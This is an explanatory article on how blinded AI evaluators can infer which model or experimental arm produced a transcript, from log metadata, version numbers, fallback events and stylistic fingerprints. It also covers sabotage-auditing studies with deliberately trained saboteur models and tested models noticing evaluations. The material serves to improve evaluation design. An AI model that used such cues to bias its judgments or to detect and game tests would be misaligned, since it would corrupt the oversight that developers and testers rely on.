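# How a blinded AI evaluator can infer which system it is testing

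## What a blinded AI evaluator is and how a blind can fail

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, compares or investigates the behavior of another AI system. Companies, government institutes and independent testers use AI evaluators because one round of testing can produce thousands of answers, or records of an agent's work so long that nobody reads them all. The evaluator often comes from the same developer as the system under test, so it might favor that system. To guard against this, testers blind the evaluator, which means they hide from it which system, or which arm of an experiment, produced the material it judges. But the evaluator can sometimes work this out from the answers themselves and the files around them.

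Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Checkpoint B is checkpoint A plus a new round of safety training. The developer takes 100 transcripts from each, removes the labels, shuffles all 200 and has its own flagship model score every transcript for harmful behavior from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. B's average score is half a point lower than A's. The safety training may explain the difference, but part of it could also be because the evaluator recognized the B transcripts and expected them to be safer.

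Anthropic has run a similar test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared two benign models with three that they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The judge was Sonnet 4.5 Internal, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal affairs. It was also one of the two benign models, so it scored its own responses as well as those of the other four models, which were all fine-tunes of it (copies with further training).

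### Three kinds of evaluator, and what each can see

A judge scores single answers or picks the better of two. Treutlein and colleagues took individual turns from coding transcripts, had each model write its own version of the turn, and asked the judge whether the response showed signs of sabotage. A judge usually sees little besides the prompt, the answer and its grading instructions, so most of the cues it gets are in the wording.

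A log reviewer reads the record of a whole task. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), such records contain instructions, responses, reasoning, tool calls and their results, and usually metadata such as timestamps, token counts and model names. In the paper's worked example, an AI reviewer sorted 1,247 transcripts from four models by how far the agent had refused its task.

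The operator decides how much of the record the reviewer sees. In Inspect Scout, the open-source library that Dubois and colleagues use, the operator can include or leave out system messages, tool calls and reasoning, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, documents a setting that can restrict the reviewer to certain messages, such as the tested model's own. The library's prompt templates can also include a transcript's metadata, so one reviewer may see only the dialogue while another also sees the model's name at the top. Dubois and colleagues advise adding context that a transcript lacks, such as the intended solution or the score the run has already received. This is sensible for accuracy, but each addition might help the reviewer guess the source. If the reviewer is an agent that can open files, what it sees also depends on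 which files are in the folder.

An auditing agent talks to the system under test, called the target. One example is Petri, which Anthropic's alignment team first built and the company Meridian Labs now develops with UK AISI's red team. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model starts from a short instruction, such as playing a user near the start of a manic episode to see whether the target supports the user's plans. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and talks with the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy.

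Petri therefore has two evaluators to blind, the auditor and the judge, and they see different things. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* distinguishes the target view, which is exactly what the tested model saw, from the auditor view, which adds the auditor's reasoning and tool calls. In Petri's original version, the judge gets a view centered on the target by default, according to Safety Research. The auditor is harder to blind. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect petri*, an operator who writes a custom system message for the auditor can use ready-made variables to insert the target's name and today's date. An auditor that starts without the name can still ask the target who made it.

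Blinding an auditing agent also conflicts somewhat with wanting it to be good at its job. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An investigator agent questions a model over many turns and then predicts which behavior the model has. An agent that does this well would probably also be good at working out other hidden facts about a model, including where it came from.

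### Why hide the source

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug and who received the placebo. This matters because hope can change how patients feel and how doctors rate an ambiguous symptom. Physicists also use blinding when they analyze data. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a subatomic particle, ran its clock at a frequency that only two people outside the team knew. The analysts had to settle their methods before they learned the frequency, so they could not adjust those methods, even unknowingly, to get the answer they expected.

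An AI evaluator may be biased by knowing which system produced an answer, as well as by knowing what result the researcher expects. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that AI judges may give higher scores to answers from related models. Dubois and colleagues list the same problem, along with self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. They add that such biases vary across datasets, so testers should measure them in their own data. They also recommend that the human raters who check an AI evaluator's work know neither its output nor what the researcher expects to find. There seems to be no good reason to hold the AI evaluator to a looser rule.

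Text is hard to blind, however. Nothing in the Fermilab data revealed the clock frequency. Pills are harder to disguise, since many patients can work out which group they are in if the drug has a distinctive side effect. Transcripts are harder still, because the evaluator has to judge the same words and actions that can reveal their source.

### From cue to verdict

A failed blind distorts a result only if a cue reaches the evaluator, the evaluator draws an inference about the source from it, and that inference changes the verdict. A cue is anything that makes one source more probable than another. The evaluator may draw the inference without stating it.

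A clue to a system's identity may not lead the evaluator to identify it, and identifying the system may not change its score. For example, a file path might contain the words "safety-run" without affecting the evaluator. The evaluator might also be able to name the right checkpoint for every transcript if asked, but still give each transcript the score it would have given without that knowledge.

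In the A/B example, suppose the evaluator guesses the right checkpoint for a share *p* of each checkpoint's transcripts, and takes *δ* points off the harm score of any transcript it attributes to B. B's transcripts then lose *pδ* points on average, and A's lose (1 − *p*)*δ*. The broken blind therefore adds the difference, (2*p* − 1)*δ*, to B's apparent advantage.

- If the guesses are no better than chance, *p* is 0.5 and the addition is zero, however large *δ* is.
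- If identity has no influence on scores, *δ* is zero and so is the addition, however good the guesses are.
- If *p* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.5, the addition is 0.3 points, which is more than half of the half-point improvement the developer was hoping to announce.

A real evaluator is unlikely to apply a fixed discount. A guess about the source probably has the most influence where the material is ambiguous, so the wording of the question matters. Treutlein and colleagues asked their judge two questions. The broad one covered any flaw, however subtle, that could indicate sabotage, and the judge flagged even the benign models some of the time. The strict one covered only clear signals, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain, and the judge never flagged the benign models. The broad question therefore leaves a judge much more room to act on a hunch about the source.

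Each link needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a model picks out its own answers doesn't show how it scores them. If a false label changes a model's scores, we still don't know whether the model would have guessed that label unaided.

Even careful blinding can fail, because the evaluator can infer the condition from the behavior it is supposed to measure. If B refuses dangerous requests more often than A, the refusals themselves point to B, and removing them would also remove the result. Drug trials have the same problem, since patients who recover tend to guess that they got the drug.

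### What exactly the evaluator identifies

"Working out the source" can mean identifying the exact model, only its family or maker, or only the condition, meaning the experimental arm. Evaluation records can contain all of these. METR's *running scans*, from the manual for a log-scanning tool by that independent testing organization, has an example filter that selects every model whose name begins with "gpt-4" (a family) and every run with the experiment label "baseline" (a condition).

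Which of these can bias the result depends on the comparison. In the A/B example, all 200 transcripts come from one developer, so an evaluator that favors its maker's products would presumably favor A and B about equally, leaving the gap between them largely unchanged. The exact model hardly matters either, as an unreleased checkpoint may have no public name to guess. Only knowledge of the condition can bias this comparison, and an evaluator can infer the condition without knowing the maker, from answers that read as though the model was trained to be cautious. If a competitor's model replaced A, the main risk would be that the evaluator could identify the maker.

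Treutlein and colleagues also ran a blind auditing game in which only the condition was secret. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts in all, and a human researcher had two hours to identify which of the five models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, while Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri's scores for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured those cases among a great deal of other erratic behavior. The aim of this game was to find the condition, and the cue was the misbehavior itself. Even so, it shows that an AI evaluator can find good evidence about a condition in single transcripts and lose it when it combines its results.

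### The tested model's own suspicions

Separately from the evaluator's inference, the system under test may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes the target as unaware that an audit is underway, but that is a design goal, and one of Petri's standard scoring dimensions checks whether it has failed. In one audit by Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was real or a test.

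The same kind of cue can help a model recognize that it is being tested and help an evaluator infer which system it is testing. Dubois and colleagues recall that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the tested model a clue that it was in a test. A path containing a checkpoint's name would give the evaluator a clue about which system produced the output.

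The remedies can conflict, though. Testers make scenarios more lifelike to counter evaluation awareness. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the task), their measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But real codebases can contain a developer's names and habits, so the material that makes the test more convincing to the target may also give the evaluator a clue about which system it is testing.

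### What Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot hid

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it called double-blind evaluation, a term easily confused with the blinding of evaluators. The pilot addressed benchmark contamination, in which a model was exposed to the test questions before the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that previously either outside testers had to show their questions to the developer or the developer had to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

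The pilot used a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how each side checks a signed code that identifies the software running in the enclave, then uploads its secret. The test runs only after both sides have approved the computation. The protection was incomplete because some of Google's proprietary code was not open to full inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

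The nonprofit evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Nothing in the procedure hid which model was under test. It begins with an agreement between the evaluator and the model's owner. AVERI's human staff decrypted the outputs and judged them. An AI judge in their place would have received every answer with its wording intact, and nothing in the enclave would have stopped it from recognizing Gemini.

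## Names, paths, dates and tool settings in the evaluation record

To blind an evaluator, testers usually start by deleting the model's name from the top of the record. The name often appears in several other places, and dates, version numbers and counts can also help the evaluator identify the model. These cues matter most for log reviewers and other evaluators that can open files.

- A **direct cue** names the system or the condition, such as "claude-opus-5" in a log header.
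- An **indirect cue** fits only some of the candidates, such as the version number of a program that only one of them ran on.
- A **relational cue** is a difference between groups of runs, for example that one group ran before the other or has more samples.

In the example of checkpoints A and B, a folder named "ckpt-B-safety" would be a direct cue. A start time before B finished training would be an indirect cue, because it rules out B. If 100 of the transcripts were dated a week later than the other 100, the gap would be a relational cue. B is A with more training, so the later group is probably from B.

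### Folders, file names and log headers

People name folders to help them find things later, so the names tend to contain the information a blind should hide. *M4Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with medical records, lists the folders behind 560 runs of Anthropic's Claude models. One is named "rebuttal-claude-opus-sonnet-20260726", which includes the model family, the two models and the date. The word "rebuttal" probably also reveals the purpose, since researchers write rebuttals to answer peer reviewers. Nobody was trying to blind these runs, but an evaluator that saw this path could guess which models it was judging and that somebody hoped the results would hold up.

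UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the logs that Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, writes after each run. By default, a file name consists of the time, the task and an identifier, as in "2024-05-29T12-38-43_math_Gprr29Mv.json". An operator can use a setting to add the model's name, but not to remove the time, which Inspect requires so that the files sort in sequence. Anyone who lists the folder can therefore see the order of the runs.

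Each file also has a header. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, it includes the model, the creation time, the versions of installed software packages, and the repository and commit of the evaluation code. A commit is a saved version of the code, identified in the log by a string of letters and digits. An evaluator with access to the repository could use that string to look up the programmer's message for the commit, which might be something like "rerun with safety checkpoint". The header's statistics also list token use under each model's name, so the name remains there even if the model field is deleted.

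Inspect's own editing tools don't fully solve this. When an operator removes a tag from a log, Inspect keeps the original tag and records who removed it and why. This history is useful for auditing, but it can still reveal the tag to a blinded evaluator. By default, Inspect also keeps the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for the company's main programming interface, lists the model's name as part of a request.

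A transcript can also carry names after someone takes it out of its folder. Transluce, which makes the transcript-review tool Docent, documents an importer that reads the task and model from an Inspect header and turns each sample into a separate record. Scoring code can also contain names. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), AI agents built benchmarks, and one agent's final scoring code saved past judgments under each task and candidate name. Collecting new answers did not refresh every judgment. A tester who improved the blinding and repeated such an evaluation might therefore get some judgments made before the improvement.

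*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, shows how a system's name could pass from one evaluator to the next. To find out why runs of Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had failed, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex the full folder of each run, including the metadata files. Codex wrote a summary, which had to include key runtime metadata, and a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classified the failure from that summary. The study compared no models at this step, so it didn't need blinding. In a blinded study, hiding the folder from the second model would not help if the first had already copied the system's name into the summary.

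### Tools, versions and message formats

The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Harnesses have different names for tools that do the same job. *Agents' Last Exam* had to merge these names to compare tool use. Its list for the tool that runs shell commands includes "Bash", "exec", "run_shell_command", "terminal" and "Execute". Instruction files also have different names, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.

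A harness reveals the maker only if it mostly runs that maker's models. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Code ran only Claude models and Codex ran only GPT models. Cursor, however, ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor itself, and the open-source harness OpenClaw ran twelve different models. Recognizing OpenClaw's tools would therefore tell an evaluator very little about the model. (The way an agent uses its tools may tell it more, but that is a cue in behavior.)

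Version numbers can be much more specific. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in restricted environments and ran Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1.206 of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 came out after those runs had finished, and Claude Code did not recognize it until version 2.1.219. The researchers therefore ran it on 2.1.220 and kept the other models on 2.1.206, a reasonable decision that they documented. As a result, "2.1.220" uniquely identifies Opus 5 in this dataset.

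An evaluator that sees an old version of Claude Code in the record can't rule out a new model. A version number shows only the earliest date on which a run could have happened, and people sometimes use old software on purpose. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Opus 5 passed 34 of 45 tasks on version 1.0.100, which dates from September 1, 2025.

Settings can reveal a run's condition as well as its model. *M4Bench* compared agents that had a written procedure for the task with agents that did not. In eight of its 28 tasks, the comparison mixed versions of Claude Code. In a ninth, the records of the runs without the procedure contained a model setting that was missing from the others. *M4Bench* excluded these nine tasks from its matched comparison because the differences might have affected the results. An evaluator could also have used such a difference to sort the runs by condition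 without reading the agents' work.

The format of the messages depends on the company serving the model. The sample responses in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* have identifiers beginning with "msg_". Anthropic's *Messages* states that the system prompt goes in a separate field because the list of messages has no "system" role. According to Anthropic, Claude's reasoning comes back in encrypted "thinking blocks". Tool call identifiers have traditionally begun with "toolu_" in Anthropic's interface and "call_" in OpenAI's.

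Amazon's Bedrock service also offers Claude, and its records differ slightly. In AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, the model appears as "anthropic.claude-fable-5", and one optional feature has the flag "fallback-credit-2026-06-09". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives the flag for Anthropic's own interface as "fallback-credit-2026-06-01". An evaluator could thus tell from the flag's date which company served the model. Flags also help to date a run. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists "compact-2026-09-04" for that model, and a record with this flag is unlikely to come from a run in June.

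Evaluation software converts much of this to a common format, so a reviewer that sees only the converted conversation will miss most of it, but the raw calls that Inspect keeps would still contain it.

### What dates rule out

*FDE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents configure software environments. If a tester deleted only the model's name from the records of one set of runs, the records would still show start times on July 28 and 29, 2026, and version 0.93.0 of the software library used to call the model. The dates rule out every model that did not yet exist, and the library version may narrow the choice further.

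However, a model can be tested before its public release. The Ruby on Rails project, which maintains a popular framework for building websites, tested a model under the code name "ox-alpha". Ruby on Rails (2026) later reported that this was GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, and reran all 63 attempts under the real name. An evaluator that ruled out GLM 5.3 Flash because it had not been released would have been wrong. An evaluator with web access could now look up the code name, so a label that hides a model during a test may not hide it later.

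Dates in the answers work differently. If a model with no search tool correctly describes an event from December 2025, its training data must extend at least that far. This rules out every candidate with an earlier knowledge cutoff (the date after which events are absent from a model's training data). Here is a hypothetical case with three candidates, in which the run took place in August 2026 and the answer describes an event from December 2025:

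| Candidate | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Fits the run date? | Fits the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | June 2025 | November 2025 | Yes | No |
| Q | January 2026 | June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| R | March 2026 | September 2026 | No | Yes |

Neither date alone identifies the model, but Q is the only candidate that fits both. To work this out, the evaluator has to know the candidates' cutoffs and release dates, which it may have learned in training.

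Mentioning a recent event is stronger evidence of a model's training cutoff than failing to mention it. An omission may mean that the cutoff came before the event, but the training data may also include little about the last few months before the cutoff, or the task may not have called for mentioning the event. A date in an answer can also come from the prompt, a file or a search result, in which case it indicates when the run happened but nothing about the model's training.

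The knowledge cutoff wouldn't help the evaluator much in telling A from B, because B starts with everything A learned and a round of safety training probably adds little knowledge of later events. The run date would help a great deal, as it would in any comparison of a system before and after a change, unless the tester runs both versions over the same period.

The date of a test may even be more informative than the model's name. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and rereleased it with added safeguards, Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, retested it. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part of Mercor's software benchmark that involves debugging from system logs and similar data. Both versions were called Fable 5, but a reviewer with both sets of records could have told them apart by date.

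### Token counts, running times and sample counts

Models read text in pieces called tokens, and different models may divide the same text differently. In one sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the same request is 535 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 412 for Claude Opus 4.8. These numbers are illustrations, and a similar example by Bricken and colleagues has 408 and 412, so neither pair reliably measures the difference. If two candidates divide a prompt into different numbers of tokens, an evaluator that has the prompt and the token count could tell which of them received it. A and B presumably divide text in the same way, so the token count would not distinguish them.

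Running times can differ greatly between systems. On the 67 easiest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Code took 289 hours in total with Claude Opus 4.8 and 20 hours with Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator that saw all the start and end times could easily tell the two apart. A single run would be much less informative, because retries and time limits also affect its length.

Inspect's logs also record how many samples the tester planned, how many finished, and which errors led to a retry. Suppose a server failed while A was running, so A has 94 finished transcripts and B has 100. The evaluator can tell the groups apart by size, but needs another clue, such as a note about the server failure, to work out which group is the safety-trained one. With relational cues like these, a single transcript that contains the words "checkpoint B" may let the evaluator identify the other 99 in its group.

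An evaluator can compare groups of transcripts if the tester runs it as an agent with access to the whole folder, but not if it scores each transcript in a separate call with no memory of the others.

### When Claude Opus 4.8 answered for Claude Fable 5

A record can also attribute an answer to the wrong model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to screen each request for dangerous topics such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer flagged requests, and that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

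Some testers saw far more switching. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The figure was about 35% on *Agents' Last Exam*.

The evidence of a switch between models depended on the software. In Anthropic's apps, users would see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to a company statement that Constellation Research quotes. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and did not mark the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written what. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback, which automatically retries the request on another model.

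A fallback event is a very strong cue for a blinded evaluator because, in the current interface, it contains the names of both models. Deleting the names would not be enough, because only requests to Claude 5 and later models can produce such an event in Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. When Bricken and colleagues published their guide on June 9, the only possible switch was from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so the presence of an event identified the system under test. Anthropic's documentation now lists six models with classifiers that can trigger a fallback, so the event's presence alone still reveals the maker but is less specific about the model.

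The same records can mislead an evaluator about who wrote an answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the model a tester requested will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. There are two ways in which this is easy to miss:

- If the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer (one that arrives piece by piece), Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text. The start of the stream has already named Fable 5, and the finished answer has two authors.
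- Once a conversation has switched, Anthropic's system may send later turns straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. These turns have no marker where the text changes hands, because no change happens within them. The response's model field and usage record still show which model answered.

When a different model answers than the one requested, Inspect stores the names of both, and its viewer shows a label such as "anthropic/claude-fable-5 (fallback → claude-opus-4-8)". This is the right way to keep an accurate record, but a reviewer that sees the label is no longer blind.

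The switched answers also cluster on the dangerous topics that a safety evaluation is likely to cover. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If a tester turned on the fallback and asked a judge to score Fable 5's answers to such questions, the judge would mostly be scoring answers from Opus 4.8. A judge that recognized Opus 4.8 from its wording would be right about the author, even though the file was labeled Fable 5.

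Testers therefore have to decide whether they are evaluating the model or the whole product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from *Agents' Last Exam* for both. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks with a switch and 22.0% on all tasks combined.

A record without a fallback event also did not prove that the safeguards had been inactive, because some of the launch safeguards were invisible to users. Anthropic later apologized for this in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

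### How weak cues add up

No study seems to have counted how often cues like these reach evaluators in blinded AI evaluations. The examples above come from documentation and from studies that mostly weren't blinded. They show that records contain these cues, but not how often testers fail to remove them or how often evaluators notice them. We can still calculate how much an evaluator could learn from a few weak cues if it noticed them.

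The strength of a cue is its probability if one candidate produced the record, divided by its probability if the other did. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 4.5% of Claude Code's runs reached the five-hour time limit, compared with 2.0% of Codex's. All else being equal, a run that reached the limit favors Claude Code over Codex by a little over 2:1.

Now suppose that an evaluator has a transcript from A or B and starts with even odds. It notices three things, with hypothetical strengths:

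- The run started late in the test period, which favors B by 2:1.
- The header has a tag that the developer used mostly for safety-trained models, which favors B by 3:1.
- The run used a newer version of the harness, which favors B by 4:1.

If the cues are independent, the evaluator can multiply the ratios. The odds become 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, or 24:1 in favor of B. That is a probability of 24/25, or 96%, even though no single cue would have been convincing alone.

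Independence here means that, once we know which checkpoint produced the transcript, one cue tells us nothing more about the others. This is often false, because cues in a record tend to have common causes. Harnesses update over time, for example, so late runs tend to use newer versions. The table shows how this changes the combined strength of those two cues:

| Cue | Probability if B | Probability if A | Ratio |
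|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version | 80% | 20% | 4:1 |
| Late start | 80% | 40% | 2:1 |
| Both, if independent | 64% | 8% | 8:1 |
| Both, if every run on the newer version started late | 80% | 20% | 4:1 |

In the last row, an evaluator that has seen the newer version already knows that the run started late, so the date adds nothing. The version and the tag together give 12:1 instead of 24:1, or a probability of 92%. If the tag also came in with the new version, all three cues together might be worth no more than the strongest one, which would give 4:1, or 80%. Dependence can raise the total in the unusual case where two cues almost never occur together under A, but in run records a common cause is the more likely problem.

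With the half-point discount from the earlier example, even an evaluator that attributed only 92% of transcripts correctly would add 0.42 points to B's apparent advantage, which is most of the gap between the checkpoints.

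## Model fingerprints in the wording of answers

Even if a tester removes every name, date and version number, so that the evaluator sees only a prompt and an answer, the answer may still contain a fingerprint, a regular pattern in wording that a reader or a program can use to identify the model. To measure how strong these patterns are, researchers train a source classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote an answer.

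### How a source classifier works

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 answers per model to train a classifier to predict from the text which model wrote an answer, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 per model. The prompts have to be the same for every model because if Claude had answered all the cooking questions, the classifier could have learned to recognize recipes instead of Claude.

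The classifier named the right assistant for 97.1% of the unseen answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. When it had to choose between only two assistants, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% (ChatGPT and DeepSeek) to 99.9% (Gemini and DeepSeek). The patterns also carried over to different prompts. In a test with four smaller open models, a classifier trained on mostly synthetic dialogues was still right 92.4% of the time on answers to prompts from real users.

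A classifier trained to identify models by their wording can only choose among the models in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. An evaluator that has never encountered the system under test might similarly mistake it for one it knows.

The results hold for newer systems. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 5,028 answers to questions about gifts, companies and brands. The answers came from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity's sonar-pro, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. A fairly simple classifier that counted short sequences of characters correctly identified the source of 97.84% of the answers from their first 800 characters. Always guessing the most common source would have been right 31.5% of the time.

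Żatuchin used only the first 800 characters of each answer because the software that collected the answers had cut many of them short. In one group of questions, 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped in the middle of a sentence, so a classifier could have recognized Gemini by its missing endings. When Żatuchin tested the classifier on answers from a different setup, in which every system could search the web and some prompts asked for sources, it recognized none of Grok's 120 answers. Part of what looks like a model's fingerprint may therefore come from the setup used to collect its answers.

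### Which features of the text identify a model

To find out what their classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained it again on each altered version:

| Version of the answers | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
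| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The classifier could identify most answers from word choice alone, since it did nearly as well when the words were in random order. Typical ChatGPT phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude's included "based on" and "according to". Openings are especially informative, and the classifier was right about half the time when given only the first token of an answer.

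Formatting also differs between models. ChatGPT tended to use headers and bold the key point of each list item, while Claude used plainer lists. In Żatuchin's newer data, 24 formatting statistics were enough to identify the model with 95.79% accuracy. Hiding brand names and all other capitalized words barely changed the main result, so the classifier did not depend on which brands a system recommended.

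Answer length is also a clue, but limiting it reduces the classifier's accuracy only slightly. When Sun and colleagues told four small open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Telling the models to use plain text reduced it to 91.4%.

Some habits are so pronounced that an evaluator might notice them without special training. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) had models write short essays on topics such as climate change and health misinformation. In the essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200. Claude Haiku 4.5 also opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But habits change between versions. The 2024 Claude Haiku model used only about 2,600 contractions per million words, so an evaluator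 that had learned the older model's style might not recognize its successor.

Recurring words and images can be even more specific clues to a model's identity. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward meant for good answers also favored creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. An unprompted mention of goblins is therefore some evidence that the system is a recent OpenAI model. The absence of goblins is very weak evidence against that, because most of those models' answers presumably don't mention them.

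When a prompt leaves the subject open, the model's choice of subject may be a cue to its identity. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models prompts as vague as "Actually," and let them continue. More than half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. Llama models wrote literature more often than anything else, and DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more often than the other families did. However, these models ran without the usual chat format, and most evaluation prompts leave much less choice of subject.

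### What survives rewriting

A paraphrase changes the words of an answer but mostly keeps its points, their order and the amount of detail. This is probably why Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the model behind 91.4% of paraphrased answers, and why its accuracy fell much further when a summary removed the detail. But the classifier had trained on thousands of paraphrased answers, so it could learn which patterns remained. An evaluator that knows a model only from its ordinary answers would probably do worse.

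In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed more of the cues. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models of different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Their classifier, which combined features of layout, grammar, wording and meaning, identified the correct model for 81.4% of the original answers, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

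Removing formatting, capitalization and punctuation, along with up to 15 words from each end, reduced accuracy to 67.0%. Having GPT-4o mini paraphrase the whole answer reduced it to 71.9%. With both changes, accuracy was still 55.9%, more than four times chance. Layout features lost most of their usefulness under this treatment, while features of wording and meaning lost less.

Accuracy also depended on how much text the classifier was given. With only 50 words of an answer that had gone through both treatments, it was right 22% to 27% of the time, and it was more accurate with the last 50 words than with the first 50.

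The task made an even larger difference. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on a new set of unaltered answers, it was right for 95.3% of those that gave advice or argued a case, but for only 35.9% when the models had rewritten a given passage and 39.4% when they had combined a set of notes. In those two tasks the prompt supplies most of the content, so the models have less room to differ. Accuracy also varied widely between models. In the task with notes, the classifier recognized all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers but only 15% of GPT-4.1's, so the average greatly understates how recognizable Claude was.

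Comparing a model's answer with other models' answers to the same prompt also makes the model easier to identify. Using only a numerical representation of each answer's meaning, the classifier was right 66.0% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 83.8% when Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average representation of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, which left mostly the differences between models. A judge that compares several answers side by side might have a similar advantage over one that scores a single answer at a time.

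### Close relatives and two checkpoints

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which share much of their training. The classifier identified the correct model 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Modarres and colleagues tested many pairs of related models, and some of their results are below. The last three pairs come from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

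| Pair | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 61.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8B student | 99.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its 2B student | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student | 74.6% |

The classifier could tell all three students from their teachers, and it could still do so with 63% to 83% accuracy after paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues. The same changes made the two Llama 3.1 models nearly indistinguishable to the classifier, whose accuracy fell to about 55%.

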